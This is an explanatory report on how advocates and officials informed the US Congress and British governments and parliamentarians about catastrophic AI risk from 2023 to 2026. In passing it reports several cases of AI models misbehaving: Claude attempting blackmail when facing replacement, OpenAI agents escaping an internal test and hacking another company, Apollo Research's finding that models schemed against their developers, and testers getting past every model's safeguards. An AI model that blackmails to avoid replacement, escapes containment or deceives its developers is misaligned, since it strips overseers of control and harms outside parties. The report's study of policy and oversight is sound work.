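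If Wasil met with staffers again, he would bring business cards, a draft bill and, because his written reply to the federal agency ran to more than 20 pages, a one-page summary. He would also talk more about superintelligence and loss of control, which he had mentioned as part of a longer list of dangers. He may have been too cautious, since the staffers were more open to these subjects than he had assumed.

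### Why little federal law followed

Wasil concluded that Congress usually keeps the status quo. A bill can fail at many stages, and in 2023 any AI law needed the support of a Democratic Senate and a Republican House. Members with proposals often ran out of time. Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced a bill on extreme AI risks on 19 December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended.

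Biden's executive order of October 2023 may also have made a law seem less urgent. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

Support from the companies faded too. In May 2023 Altman agreed with Graham that an agency should license AI and be able to revoke licences. Two years later he told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to make companies seek government approval before releasing powerful models.

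Congress passed the Take It Down Act in spring 2025, making it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made images. The law addressed a harm with identifiable victims and had few opponents. Warnings about future AI systems concern harms that do not yet have victims who can testify, and the proposals that accompanied these warnings would have restricted some of the country's most valuable companies.

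### Research, lobbying and placed fellows

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, thought that people worried about AI were partly to blame. In a series of essays in 2025, he argued that AI safety funders had paid for plenty of policy research but neglected the work of telling politicians about it. He reasoned that the value of policy work is the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of the advocacy behind them, so improving the ideas achieves almost nothing when the advocacy has almost no power.

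Green-Lowe argued that policy ideas don't spread by themselves, because companies fight them and staffers lack time. He accepted that technical safety ideas can, because engineers want their systems to work. He imagined a staffer who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas, each with 20 topics and 25 proposals per topic. That makes 3,000 proposals, which leaves one hour a year for each, much of it interrupted.

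Green-Lowe's calculation is too pessimistic, because staffers don't divide their time evenly. They spend it on whichever issues are active, and in 2023 dozens of them met with Wasil. Green-Lowe was also raising money for his own lobbying group when he wrote. But his main point fits what Wasil found, since most of the policy specialists Wasil consulted before his meetings had never spoken to a congressional staffer.

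Defenders of research argued that lobbying sooner would have meant asking for the wrong things or for nothing in particular. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, recalled in 2023 that two years earlier it had been hard to know which policies would help. Advocates of outreach replied that the published ideas were still closer to general topics, such as "licensing", than to laws. The staffers who asked Wasil for a draft bill wanted something that neither a research paper nor a persuasive meeting provides. Funders may have neglected legal drafting more than either research or outreach.

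Some specialists also feared that clumsy advocates would make the subject look ridiculous. One prominent figure told Wasil not to go to Washington. Wasil thought the fear was reasonable but excessive, and that it discouraged people from telling officials plainly what they believed.

A less public approach was to put experts inside government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit founded in 2022, pays technically trained fellows to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A fellow can answer a legislator's questions every day and may seem more neutral than a lobbyist. The experiments with briefings on veterans' bills give this some support.

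In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon, which pays the fellows, was funded largely by Open Philanthropy, whose main donors were the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics told Politico that the network was steering Congress's attention towards speculative disasters and away from present harms such as biased algorithms. They also said licensing would protect leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, with which Open Philanthropy had ties. Horizon replied that it did not tell fellows what to think.

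That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies were supporting another set of AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The worry about undue influence therefore applies to any privately paid staff, whatever their funder believes. Congress could largely remove that worry by paying for its own experts. Its Office of Technology Assessment did similar work until Congress closed it in 1995.

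No one has shown that a Horizon fellow acted improperly, but the connection gave opponents a reason to distrust the warning. Work done in private is also hard to evaluate. Wasil noted that good relationships are a useful step but may not lead to anything, and that outsiders cannot check claims about them.

### Vance, "AI 2027" and the hearing of June 2025

Official language changed with the new administration. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. In April the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a scenario in which American and Chinese developers race to build superintelligence and, in one of two endings, the AI kills nearly everyone.

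Vice President Vance had read the scenario within seven weeks. In May he told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he worried about such things. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI got out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on.

Many members of the House said much the same on 25 June, at a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (*Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). They talked about loss of control far more openly than senators had in May 2023. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and announced a bill to require that AGI be aligned with human values. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude, facing replacement, had tried to blackmail an executive. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said Dunn shouldn't worry,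 because American companies look for such behaviour and publish what they find, but Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt "a lot better".

Clark told the committee that America could win the race to powerful AI and that winning was necessary but not enough. He expected such systems by late 2026 or early 2027. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who lobbied for the AI Policy Network, said there were two races, one between the United States and China for commercial and military advantage, and another, as superintelligence approached, of "humanity against time".

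Members mostly heard about the first of Beall's races. Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, wanted the country to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, and Zach Nunn, a Republican, called AI the Manhattan Project of his generation. Dusty Johnson, another Republican, said the testimony must have scared many of his colleagues and asked if getting safety right would slow the country down. Clark compared safety features to airbags, which help sell cars. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, answered "Absolutely" when Johnson asked if too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down.

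Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked Clark how Anthropic handled possible conflicts of interest, given that members of its team had held roles at Open Philanthropy and in the Biden administration. Clark answered that the company had a simple goal, to win the race and make reliable technology.

The table compares what witnesses asked Congress to do in 2023 and 2025.

| Witness | Date | Main requests |
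|---|---|---|
| Altman | May 2023 | An agency to license the most capable models; required safety tests; independent audits |
| Russell | July 2023 | Safety requirements, with removal from the market for systems that break them |
| Bourgon | November 2023 | A chip registry; power to halt dangerous development; an international bar on smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree it is safe |
| Clark | June 2025 | Stronger chip export controls; more federal capacity to test models; faster use of AI by federal agencies |
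| Beall | June 2025 | A classified testing programme for loss of control; tighter export controls; narrow talks with China if uncontrollable AI seemed imminent |

The requests for binding limits on American companies had shrunk while the forecasts had grown shorter, though the comparison is rough because these are different people with different interests. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked Clark if some high-risk systems should face mandatory checks by outsiders. Clark thought it was too early and that experts should first agree on the tests, ideally within a year. By his own forecast, powerful AI would arrive about six months after that. The House was also debating whether to block state AI laws. Clark supported a federal framework but wanted states to remain able to act if Congress failed to produce one.

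### The objection that warnings feed a race

Some critics think warning officials about advanced AI does more harm than good. A government that believes AI will decide which country dominates the century has a strong reason to build it first. People who give these warnings usually claim that advanced AI will be immensely powerful and that nobody may be able to control it. Officials find the first claim much easier to accept because they already know how to respond to a powerful technology. The Einstein–Szilard letter of 1939 had much the same effect.

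Under what Wasil calls the "standard DC playbook", the usual response to a new and dangerous technology is for the United States to lead in it so that no adversary can spring a surprise. This makes sense if the main danger is a hostile government using the technology. It fails if the technology may escape its owners' control, because the United States would then only be the first to lose control of it.

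The best-known warning that pointed towards a race is *Situational Awareness*, a long essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, published in June 2024. He argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible, that AI systems could then do a decade of AI research in a year or less, and that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. He urged the government to protect AI laboratories from Chinese spies and predicted that it would eventually take charge of their work. Ivanka Trump recommended the essay to her followers that September.

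In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, put a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI at the top of its recommendations. Critics pointed out that its report offered little evidence that China had such a programme. The recommendation resembles the argument in Aschenbrenner's essay, though no one has shown that the essay caused it. By June 2025 members of both parties were also using the Manhattan Project comparison.

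Aschenbrenner took loss of control seriously, and he answers the objection by arguing that a lead gives time for safety work. Suppose a developer needs six months of it before it can trust its next system. If the developer is a year ahead of its rivals, it can do the work and stay in front, but if it is two months ahead, it must skip most of the work or fall behind. This argument is correct but incomplete. The leader has to be willing to use its lead for safety work, American companies also race one another, and a national crash programme would give China a reason to speed up, which would shrink the lead.

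In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a related case against a Manhattan Project for AI. They argued that China would almost certainly notice such a project and would not wait for its rival to gain permanent superiority. It might sabotage the project's computers or, at worst, attack them. They hoped this mutual threat would deter both countries from seeking dominance. That depends on each side seeing what the other is building, which is much harder with software than with missile silos.

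Another reply is that silence would not have prevented a race. China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Companies seeking electricity, contracts and lighter regulation have a strong incentive to tell officials that AI is decisive. If people worried about safety say nothing, officials will hear only the argument for speed. This reply is a persuasive defence of warning officials in general, but it doesn't excuse warnings that dwell on AI's power and mention the problem of controlling it only in passing. Wasil later advised advocates to explain to officials how people might lose control of AI, instead of telling them that it matters for national security, which officials knew by then.

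Bourgon offers the most direct alternative to racing. Advanced AI needs many specialised chips, and the United States and its allies largely control the supply. These countries could agree to limits among themselves, deny chips to countries that refused, and apply the same rules to every member, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. China might see the export controls as an attempt to hold it back, so the promise of equal treatment would have to be credible. Wasil adds that officials in Washington will judge any such deal mainly by American interests. He also cautions against assuming that all Republicans are hawks, since Ronald Reagan championed arms control talks.

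People in China were also discussing AI's risks, though Mahnken suspected that nobody there was. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and in November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promise was narrow and neither side had to give up much, but it shows that rivals can agree on a limit when both fear the same accident.

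Near the end of the June hearing, Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their AI systems, and whether the consequences would be global even if the United States made its own AI safe. If so, winning the AI race would not make the United States safe, and it would be in Washington's own interest for Chinese AI to be safe too. Tokuda had run out of time, so she asked the witnesses to reply in writing.

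## Informing British prime ministers, 2023–2026

In Britain the warnings about AI went almost directly to the prime minister, whereas in Washington they went to many members of Congress and staffers, none of whom could pass a law alone. A British government with a secure majority in the House of Commons can usually pass any bill it wants, and it can act quickly, as when Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 in less than a week. Yet Britain still has no law that requires developers of frontier AI to guard against catastrophe, though three prime ministers have held office since the warnings reached Downing Street in 2023.

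### How Rishi Sunak changed course in 2023

On 29 March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper (a statement of planned policy) that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. On 24 April the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in funding. Its main purpose was to give Britain its own expertise in the technology behind ChatGPT and help public services use it.

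On 24 May 2023, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in Downing Street. Their joint statement listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which all three executives had signed, and Sunak assured the public that the government was looking at the matter very carefully. On 7 June he announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety.

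On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as the taskforce's chair. In April he had warned in the *Financial Times* about a race to "God-like AI", and under him the taskforce studied the dangers of frontier models. The taskforce had changed its purpose within eight weeks of being announced. The chair of a House of Lords committee later asked about the government's "pivot away and shift in emphasis" since the white paper.

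It is harder to say who convinced Sunak. Official language changed on the day he met the company heads, which suggests that they influenced him. But the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had left Google at the start of May to speak freely about AI's dangers, and the press was covering the subject heavily. Sunak also had advisers who took the danger seriously, including Henry de Zoete, his AI adviser in Downing Street, and Matt Clifford, a technology investor whom the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) lists as the prime minister's representative for the summit. Advisers can answer questions every week, so they probably had more chances to persuade him than Altman and the other company heads, who had one well-publicised meeting.

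These channels already had ties to the AI industry, and those ties later grew. Sunak became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. In 2026 Clifford took a role at Anthropic that Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, described as global lobbying. In the committee's letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she objected to Clifford's plan to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research. None of this shows that either man gave or took bad advice in 2023.

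In a speech on 26 October 2023, Sunak said that, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely. He also said Britain would not "rush to regulate", because governments could not write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He said he would set up an AI Safety Institute to study AI first.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Leading companies agreed that governments could test their models before release, but the agreement was voluntary.

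Sunak could have gone further by legislating. *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), an interim report published that August by MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, urged him to include a tightly focused AI bill in the next King's Speech, which lists the government's bills for the coming session. The speech came five days after the summit and contained no such bill. Sunak was informed, apparently convinced, and had made the subject a priority, but he preferred research to law. In February 2024 his ministers accepted that binding rules for the most capable models would eventually be necessary, once they understood the risks better.

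### What the AI Security Institute can and cannot see

The institute gives ministers a source of information that neither companies nor campaigners control. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described the institute's mission as minimising surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. If a minister wants to know whether a model could help someone break into a hospital's computers, the institute's staff can test the model on a simulated network. They can also run the same test on models from rival companies, whereas a company can't easily test its competitors' unreleased models.

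By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, far more than a typical parliamentary committee or charity has for the subject. Keir Starmer, who became prime minister in July 2024, appointed the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, as his AI adviser, so its test results could reach him directly through her.

The institute published its first report on trends in frontier AI in December 2025, after testing more than 30 models. By then, the best models were completing apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. Testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined, although this took hours instead of minutes on some newer models.

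But the institute needs the companies' permission to test their models. In 2024 Computer Weekly reported that MPs were concerned about claims in Politico that the institute had been unable to test some models before release, despite the Bletchley agreement. The MPs wanted the next government to publicly name any developer that withheld its models, according to UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*. Access then improved, and by the end of that year the institute and its American counterpart had published results from pre-release tests of new Anthropic and OpenAI models.

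A foreign government can also be an obstacle. At a hearing on 8 July 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, said the United States had delayed Britain's access to certain advanced models in the preceding weeks. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) shows that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, did not dispute this. Byrne did not say whether the delay affected the institute's tests.

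In November the same committee, now called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, reported in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release or disclosure of incidents. It also does not oblige a company to act if the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees. The institute is not a regulator and cannot stop a release.

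The institute is also better at informing ministers than at informing Parliament. In July 2026 Byrne's committee asked to meet the institute's staff, and on 7 September it complained to the institute's director that the request had not been confirmed until that week (Business and Trade Committee, 2026). Legislators who want to check what ministers have heard may have to rely on companies and campaigners.

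### The bill that Labour promised

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation" on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The new government made a similar commitment in that month's King's Speech, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). In November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he expected a law within a year and that it would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding.

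In early 2025 ministers began to talk less about danger. In January Starmer launched Clifford's plan for growth through AI. On 11 February Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. Three days later Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told MPs that the new name better reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. Later that month the *Guardian* reported, citing unnamed Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the AI bill to align with President Trump's administration.

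During 2025, ministers' written answers in Parliament moved away from the promised legislation. On 31 March, Feryal Clark, a technology minister, said the government was "clear in its ambition to bring forward legislation" on the most powerful systems (Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*). When an MP asked whether the AI Security Institute would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied on 18 July that most AI systems should be "regulated at the point of use" by existing regulators. In October, Lloyd of Effra (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave the Lords much the same answer.

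Regulating at the point of use means that a medical regulator deals with AI in hospitals and a financial one with AI in banks. This is reasonable for a biased diagnostic tool, because somebody has chosen to use it and a regulator can hold them responsible. It does little about a model that causes harm from inside its developer's laboratory. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and hacked another company, Hugging Face, before any customer had used them.

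Ministers did take one relevant power. Rough writes that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets them make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but that they had not used it by October. It is doubtful that they could use a power aimed mainly at illegal content to set up a system for testing frontier models.

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a wide-ranging AI bill. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), it proposed a single independent regulator, a ban on some uses of AI and prior approval for others that pose a high risk to human rights. The committee pointed out that regulators cannot test systems before release or block dangerous ones, but it wrote mostly about discrimination, privacy and people's right to challenge automated decisions. Labour had promised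 a narrow law for a handful of companies. The committee wanted rules for the whole supply chain, which would take longer to write and meet more opposition.

Byrne's committee came closer to the original promise. It opened an inquiry on 13 October with former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, who said they had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Five weeks later the committee published a list of ten gaps in Britain's framework, including no power to halt a model's deployment, no mandatory incident reporting, weak controls on models that companies use internally, and poor whistleblower protection.

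The government's reply to the human rights committee was due by 14 November. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers published it on 20 November and stressed the role of existing specialist regulators. Campaigners seem to have missed it, since the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), dated 1 December, still complained that no reply had appeared.

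### Lost attention or a deliberate choice

One explanation for the lack of a law is that attention lapsed after the change of government. Sunak lost office eight months after Bletchley, and Starmer had to deal with a weak economy. The technology secretary changed in September 2025 and the prime minister in the summer of 2026, so new people had to learn the subject each time.

But many of the people who understood the subject stayed or came back. Clifford advised both Sunak and Starmer, the institute survived, and de Zoete now runs it. Labour also took office with a firmer promise than any Sunak had made. MPs and peers kept asking about the bill, some at the urging of the campaign group ControlAI, so ministers had not forgotten it.

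The evidence for a deliberate choice is stronger. Sunak had already decided against an early law when public attention was at its height. Narayan told Byrne's committee in July 2026 that Britain's AI growth zones, areas with faster planning approval for data centres, had supported more than £28 billion of private investment. He had also negotiated for 100,000 advanced chips, which Britain can't yet make. Byrne noted that many of the zones' beneficiaries were American companies. A minister in this position has good reason to avoid a law that those companies dislike.

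By October Narayan was defending the decision openly. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the electricity and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that copies unlicensed work risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is much weaker than a ban. Narayan's argument also does not address the main problem, which is that a superintelligence built in California or China would endanger Britain just as much.

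American pressure is harder to prove than the economic motive. Nobody has published an American demand that Britain drop the bill, and the *Guardian*'s report is the most direct evidence. But Britain's dependence on the United States is clear enough. In September 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the United Nations that Britain would broker global standards for frontier AI. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* notes that Trump had told the same meeting hours earlier that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". Stan's *'Rise to this moment'* (2026) reports that Burnham also used his speech to announce a partnership with the United States on AI defence.

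By the autumn of 2026, the incidents, the committees and the former employees had put AI back in the news and brought it to the prime minister's attention, but ministers still planned no bill. This allows a rough test of the two explanations. If ministers had simply lost interest, the renewed attention should have made a bill more likely.

### Burnham and the "Manchester Compact"

Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis on Saturday 28 November 2026. He pressed them on what they were seeing in their own research, how worried they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A four-page letter to him from the AI Security Institute (2026) is dated the next day. On Monday he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees, and had the letter published that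 afternoon.

De Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the institute's research director, wrote that companies were now using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be accelerating development. They believed, though they remained "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control it. They warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way (Self (2026), in *Burnham*).

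The institute knows less about this subject from its own tests. Its staff can measure how well a finished model hacks, but a company's own records show how much of its research AI is doing. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the letter cited OpenAI's valuation of its research agents' work and Anthropic's figure for the share of work that AI led. A legal right to such records would help the institute more here than earlier access to models.

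Burnham told the committee that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He proposed that the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. It would have four parts: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks; and AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Budget had just added £500 million for purposes including tests of frontier AI and better cyber defences.

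This was a change of tone from a government that, on 22 September, had still not signed a Finnish-led declaration that AI should remain under human control (Wingate, 2026, in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*). But when asked about a British AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first.

There is a decent argument for this order, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China, largely beyond the reach of British law, and a company that disliked British rules could keep its models out of the country. But the European Union and California both legislated without waiting for a treaty. Unlike a compact, a duty to report incidents in Britain or a legal right for the institute to test models sold there would not need American or Chinese consent, and Trump has already said that he opposes curbs.

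Burnham wants the compact agreed at the G20 summit in November 2027. By then, if the AI Futures Project is right, a company may already have AI that does research better than any human. Burnham accepted that governments might have to start putting safeguards in place before the summit, but he gave no date for a bill.

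## ControlAI's briefings of British parliamentarians, 2024–2026

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants an international ban on developing superintelligence, was telling British MPs and peers why some scientists fear that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Ministers were meanwhile backing away from the AI law they had promised. ControlAI began in 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. By 5 May 2026, 125 legislators in London, Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast had signed its public statement. This is one of the best-documented attempts to inform a legislature about AI strategic risk, though most of the documentation comes from ControlAI or people close to it.

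### From a cold email to a public statement

ControlAI first looked for parliamentarians with an interest in AI. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reports that this was slow and that emailing people without an introduction worked better than expected. Leticia García Martínez, who leads the group's work with British parliamentarians, kept writing to those who did not reply. None of them got angry, and some thanked her.

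A briefing takes about 45 minutes, and two of the group's staff usually attend. They explain the warning and the reasons for it, then ask the parliamentarian to sign a statement. The statement notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It praises specialised AI for science and medicine but says superintelligent systems would "compromise national and global security". It calls on Britain to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

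After the meeting, the staff ask for introductions to colleagues and ask supporters to do more, such as speaking publicly about extinction, questioning ministers or proposing amendments. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Miotti, Amadori and Alfour compare the process to a sales funnel, in which staff count how many people reach each stage and try to raise the number. They argue that even a new graduate can work towards a clear numerical target without fooling themselves about progress. The drawback is that staff will tend to pursue what they can easily count, such as signatures, over results that are much harder to count, such as a minister changing their mind.

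Constituents take part through a tool on ControlAI's website that helps them email their representatives. According to García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to get because nobody wanted to be first. The number of supporters then grew steadily to 40 or 50, one briefing at a time. After that, supporters began introducing their colleagues, more constituents wrote in, and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted.

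### What parliamentarians knew and what persuaded them

About 80–85% of the parliamentarians in the first 70 or so meetings were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had used ChatGPT occasionally, perhaps for help with a speech. An MP typically had three to five staffers, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers had none. Several MPs and staffers said technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks. Many were surprised to learn that a model can deceive its users or resist being shut down without an engineer having programmed it to.

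García Martínez found that opening with "AI poses an extinction risk" prompted the question "How so?", which a campaigner lacked the authority to answer convincingly. Opening with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and handing over the list of signatories worked better. Parliamentarians would read the names, sometimes remarking that even Bill Gates had signed.

A list of eminent people who are worried is an efficient way to get a busy legislator's attention, but it doesn't show that they are right, and it leaves out the researchers who disagree. García Martínez wanted parliamentarians to be able to explain the reasons for concern themselves, so the briefings also used simple lines such as "AI is grown, not built", an argument that American senators had also heard in 2023.

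For evidence, the staff used an experiment by Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, in which leading models sometimes schemed against their developers' intentions. They also brought newspaper articles, which parliamentarians often asked to keep, and a YouGov poll that ControlAI had helped to run. In the poll, 87% of British respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

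Another argument compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must first show that they are safe. García Martínez reports that people usually understood this, though the conversation could turn to bridges instead of AI. The comparison leaves out that there is no agreed test for proving a superintelligence safe, whereas engineers know how to test whether a bridge will hold. ControlAI considers the lack of such a test a reason not to build superintelligence.

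The objections were mostly that AI was not impressive enough to worry about or that nobody could do anything about it. One staffer said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Some suspected that company heads were exaggerating AI's power in order to attract investors. ControlAI's staff answered that scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton had given the same warning, and that some employees had risked losing millions of dollars in shares to speak out. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop a dangerous project. Others thought a machine would have to be conscious or evil to scheme. Still others saw no hope of controlling AI when governments could not even remove videos of suicides from the internet.

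By the time of the second account, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person and 14 to staffers alone. Party mattered less than she had expected, and less than a background in computing or in a problem, such as climate change, that also requires international cooperation. One parliamentarian interrupted to complain that it was possible to "go home very aware and still not know what to do". The staff then began suggesting next steps earlier. Akash Wasil had learned the same lesson from congressional staffers in 2023.

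### Two conversion rates and 160,000 messages

ControlAI has published figures at several dates, and they do not all count the same thing.

| Period or date | Reported figures |
|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | More than 70 UK parliamentarians briefed |
| December 2024 to January 2026 | More than 200 parliamentarians briefed in all countries; more than 110 UK supporters; more than 160,000 messages to US and UK lawmakers |
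| February 2026 | 140 introductory briefings in Britain |
| March 2026 | 279 lawmakers briefed in all countries, and more than 90 US congressional offices |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 UK supporters after more than 160 meetings |
| Later, undated | More than 195,000 messages |

The group has also reported two success rates. In May 2025 García Martínez wrote that "1 in 3" of the lawmakers she had met supported the campaign. Andrea Miotti (2026), the group's chief executive, later put the rate at about "1 in 2". A 2026 Effective Altruism Forum assessment, co-written by a pseudonymous volunteer called lgonza, gives the exact figure as 48.5%, which excludes politicians who already supported the campaign when their meeting began and those who signed without a meeting.

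Leaving out existing supporters would, if anything, lower the rate, so the rise must have another cause. The most likely cause is time, because the first rate covers the difficult early months, and some people briefed then may have signed later. If both rates apply to all the meetings held by each date, about 23 of the first 70 meetings led to a signature, and about 78 of the first 160 did. That means roughly 55 of the 90 later meetings, or about 61%, produced a signature, which fits García Martínez's account that the work became much easier.

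The same arithmetic suggests that about 47 of the 125 supporters signed without being persuaded by a meeting. Some will have signed because a colleague did. According to lgonza, constituents' emails alone brought in only about five to ten supporters.

About 30,000 people sent the 160,000 messages, an average of more than five each. Most of the messages probably went to American lawmakers, since the group's British subscribers had sent just over 10,000 emails. Americans can each write to two senators and a representative, so five messages may mean only two rounds of writing. The number of messages is therefore a poor measure of how many voters are worried.

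Ten thousand emails for five to ten supporters is 1,000 to 2,000 emails per signature, compared with about two meetings per signature. But this comparison leaves out any help the emails gave in getting MPs to accept meetings. The emails also used very few of ControlAI's resources, while the 160 meetings took about three staff 16 months.

### The comparison with eight other campaigns

The assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum is only partly independent. Members of Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found, wrote it. ControlAI also commented on a draft and supplied much of the data. The assessment discloses all this.

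It compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns on how fast they recruited supporters, how many staff they needed and what advantages they started with. The table uses its figures, with annual rates calculated where it gives none.

| Campaign | Who signed up | Time taken | Sign-ups per year | Staff working on Parliament | Sign-ups per such staffer per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 legislators | 16 months | 94 | About 3 | 31 |
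| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against climate policies | About 50 signatories | 3 years | 17 | 0.5–2, informal | 8–33 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 3–5 | 2–3 |
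| Results UK, on international development | 375 members of parliamentary groups | 40 years | 9 | 6–8 | 1–2 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign's pledge | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | Not comparable | 1–3 | Not comparable |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | 12 months | Not comparable | Unknown | Unknown |

lgonza concludes from these figures that ControlAI was among the fastest of the nine campaigns and among the most efficient for the size of its staff. It also had the worst starting position, because every other campaign had at least one advantage, such as founders with political connections, famous supporters, a sympathetic public or an established organisation, and ControlAI had none. ControlAI faced strong competition for officials' attention as well. Between late 2024 and late 2025, ministers in the technology department held at least 314 meetings about AI with industry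 and none with ControlAI.

The first conclusion is weaker than it looks, because ControlAI's total includes 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and about half of the remaining 93 are peers. That leaves about 46 MPs in 16 months, or 35 a year. Zero Hour signed up MPs at the same rate, with 192 in five and a half years, and the People's Pledge signed them up more than twice as fast. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024, three months before the start date lgonza uses, which would reduce ControlAI's overall rate from 94 a year to 75.

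The Big Ask may have recruited MPs much faster than the table suggests. Its 412 MPs signed an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition that lapses at the end of each session. If they all signed in the 2005–06 session, it recruited about 275 a year.

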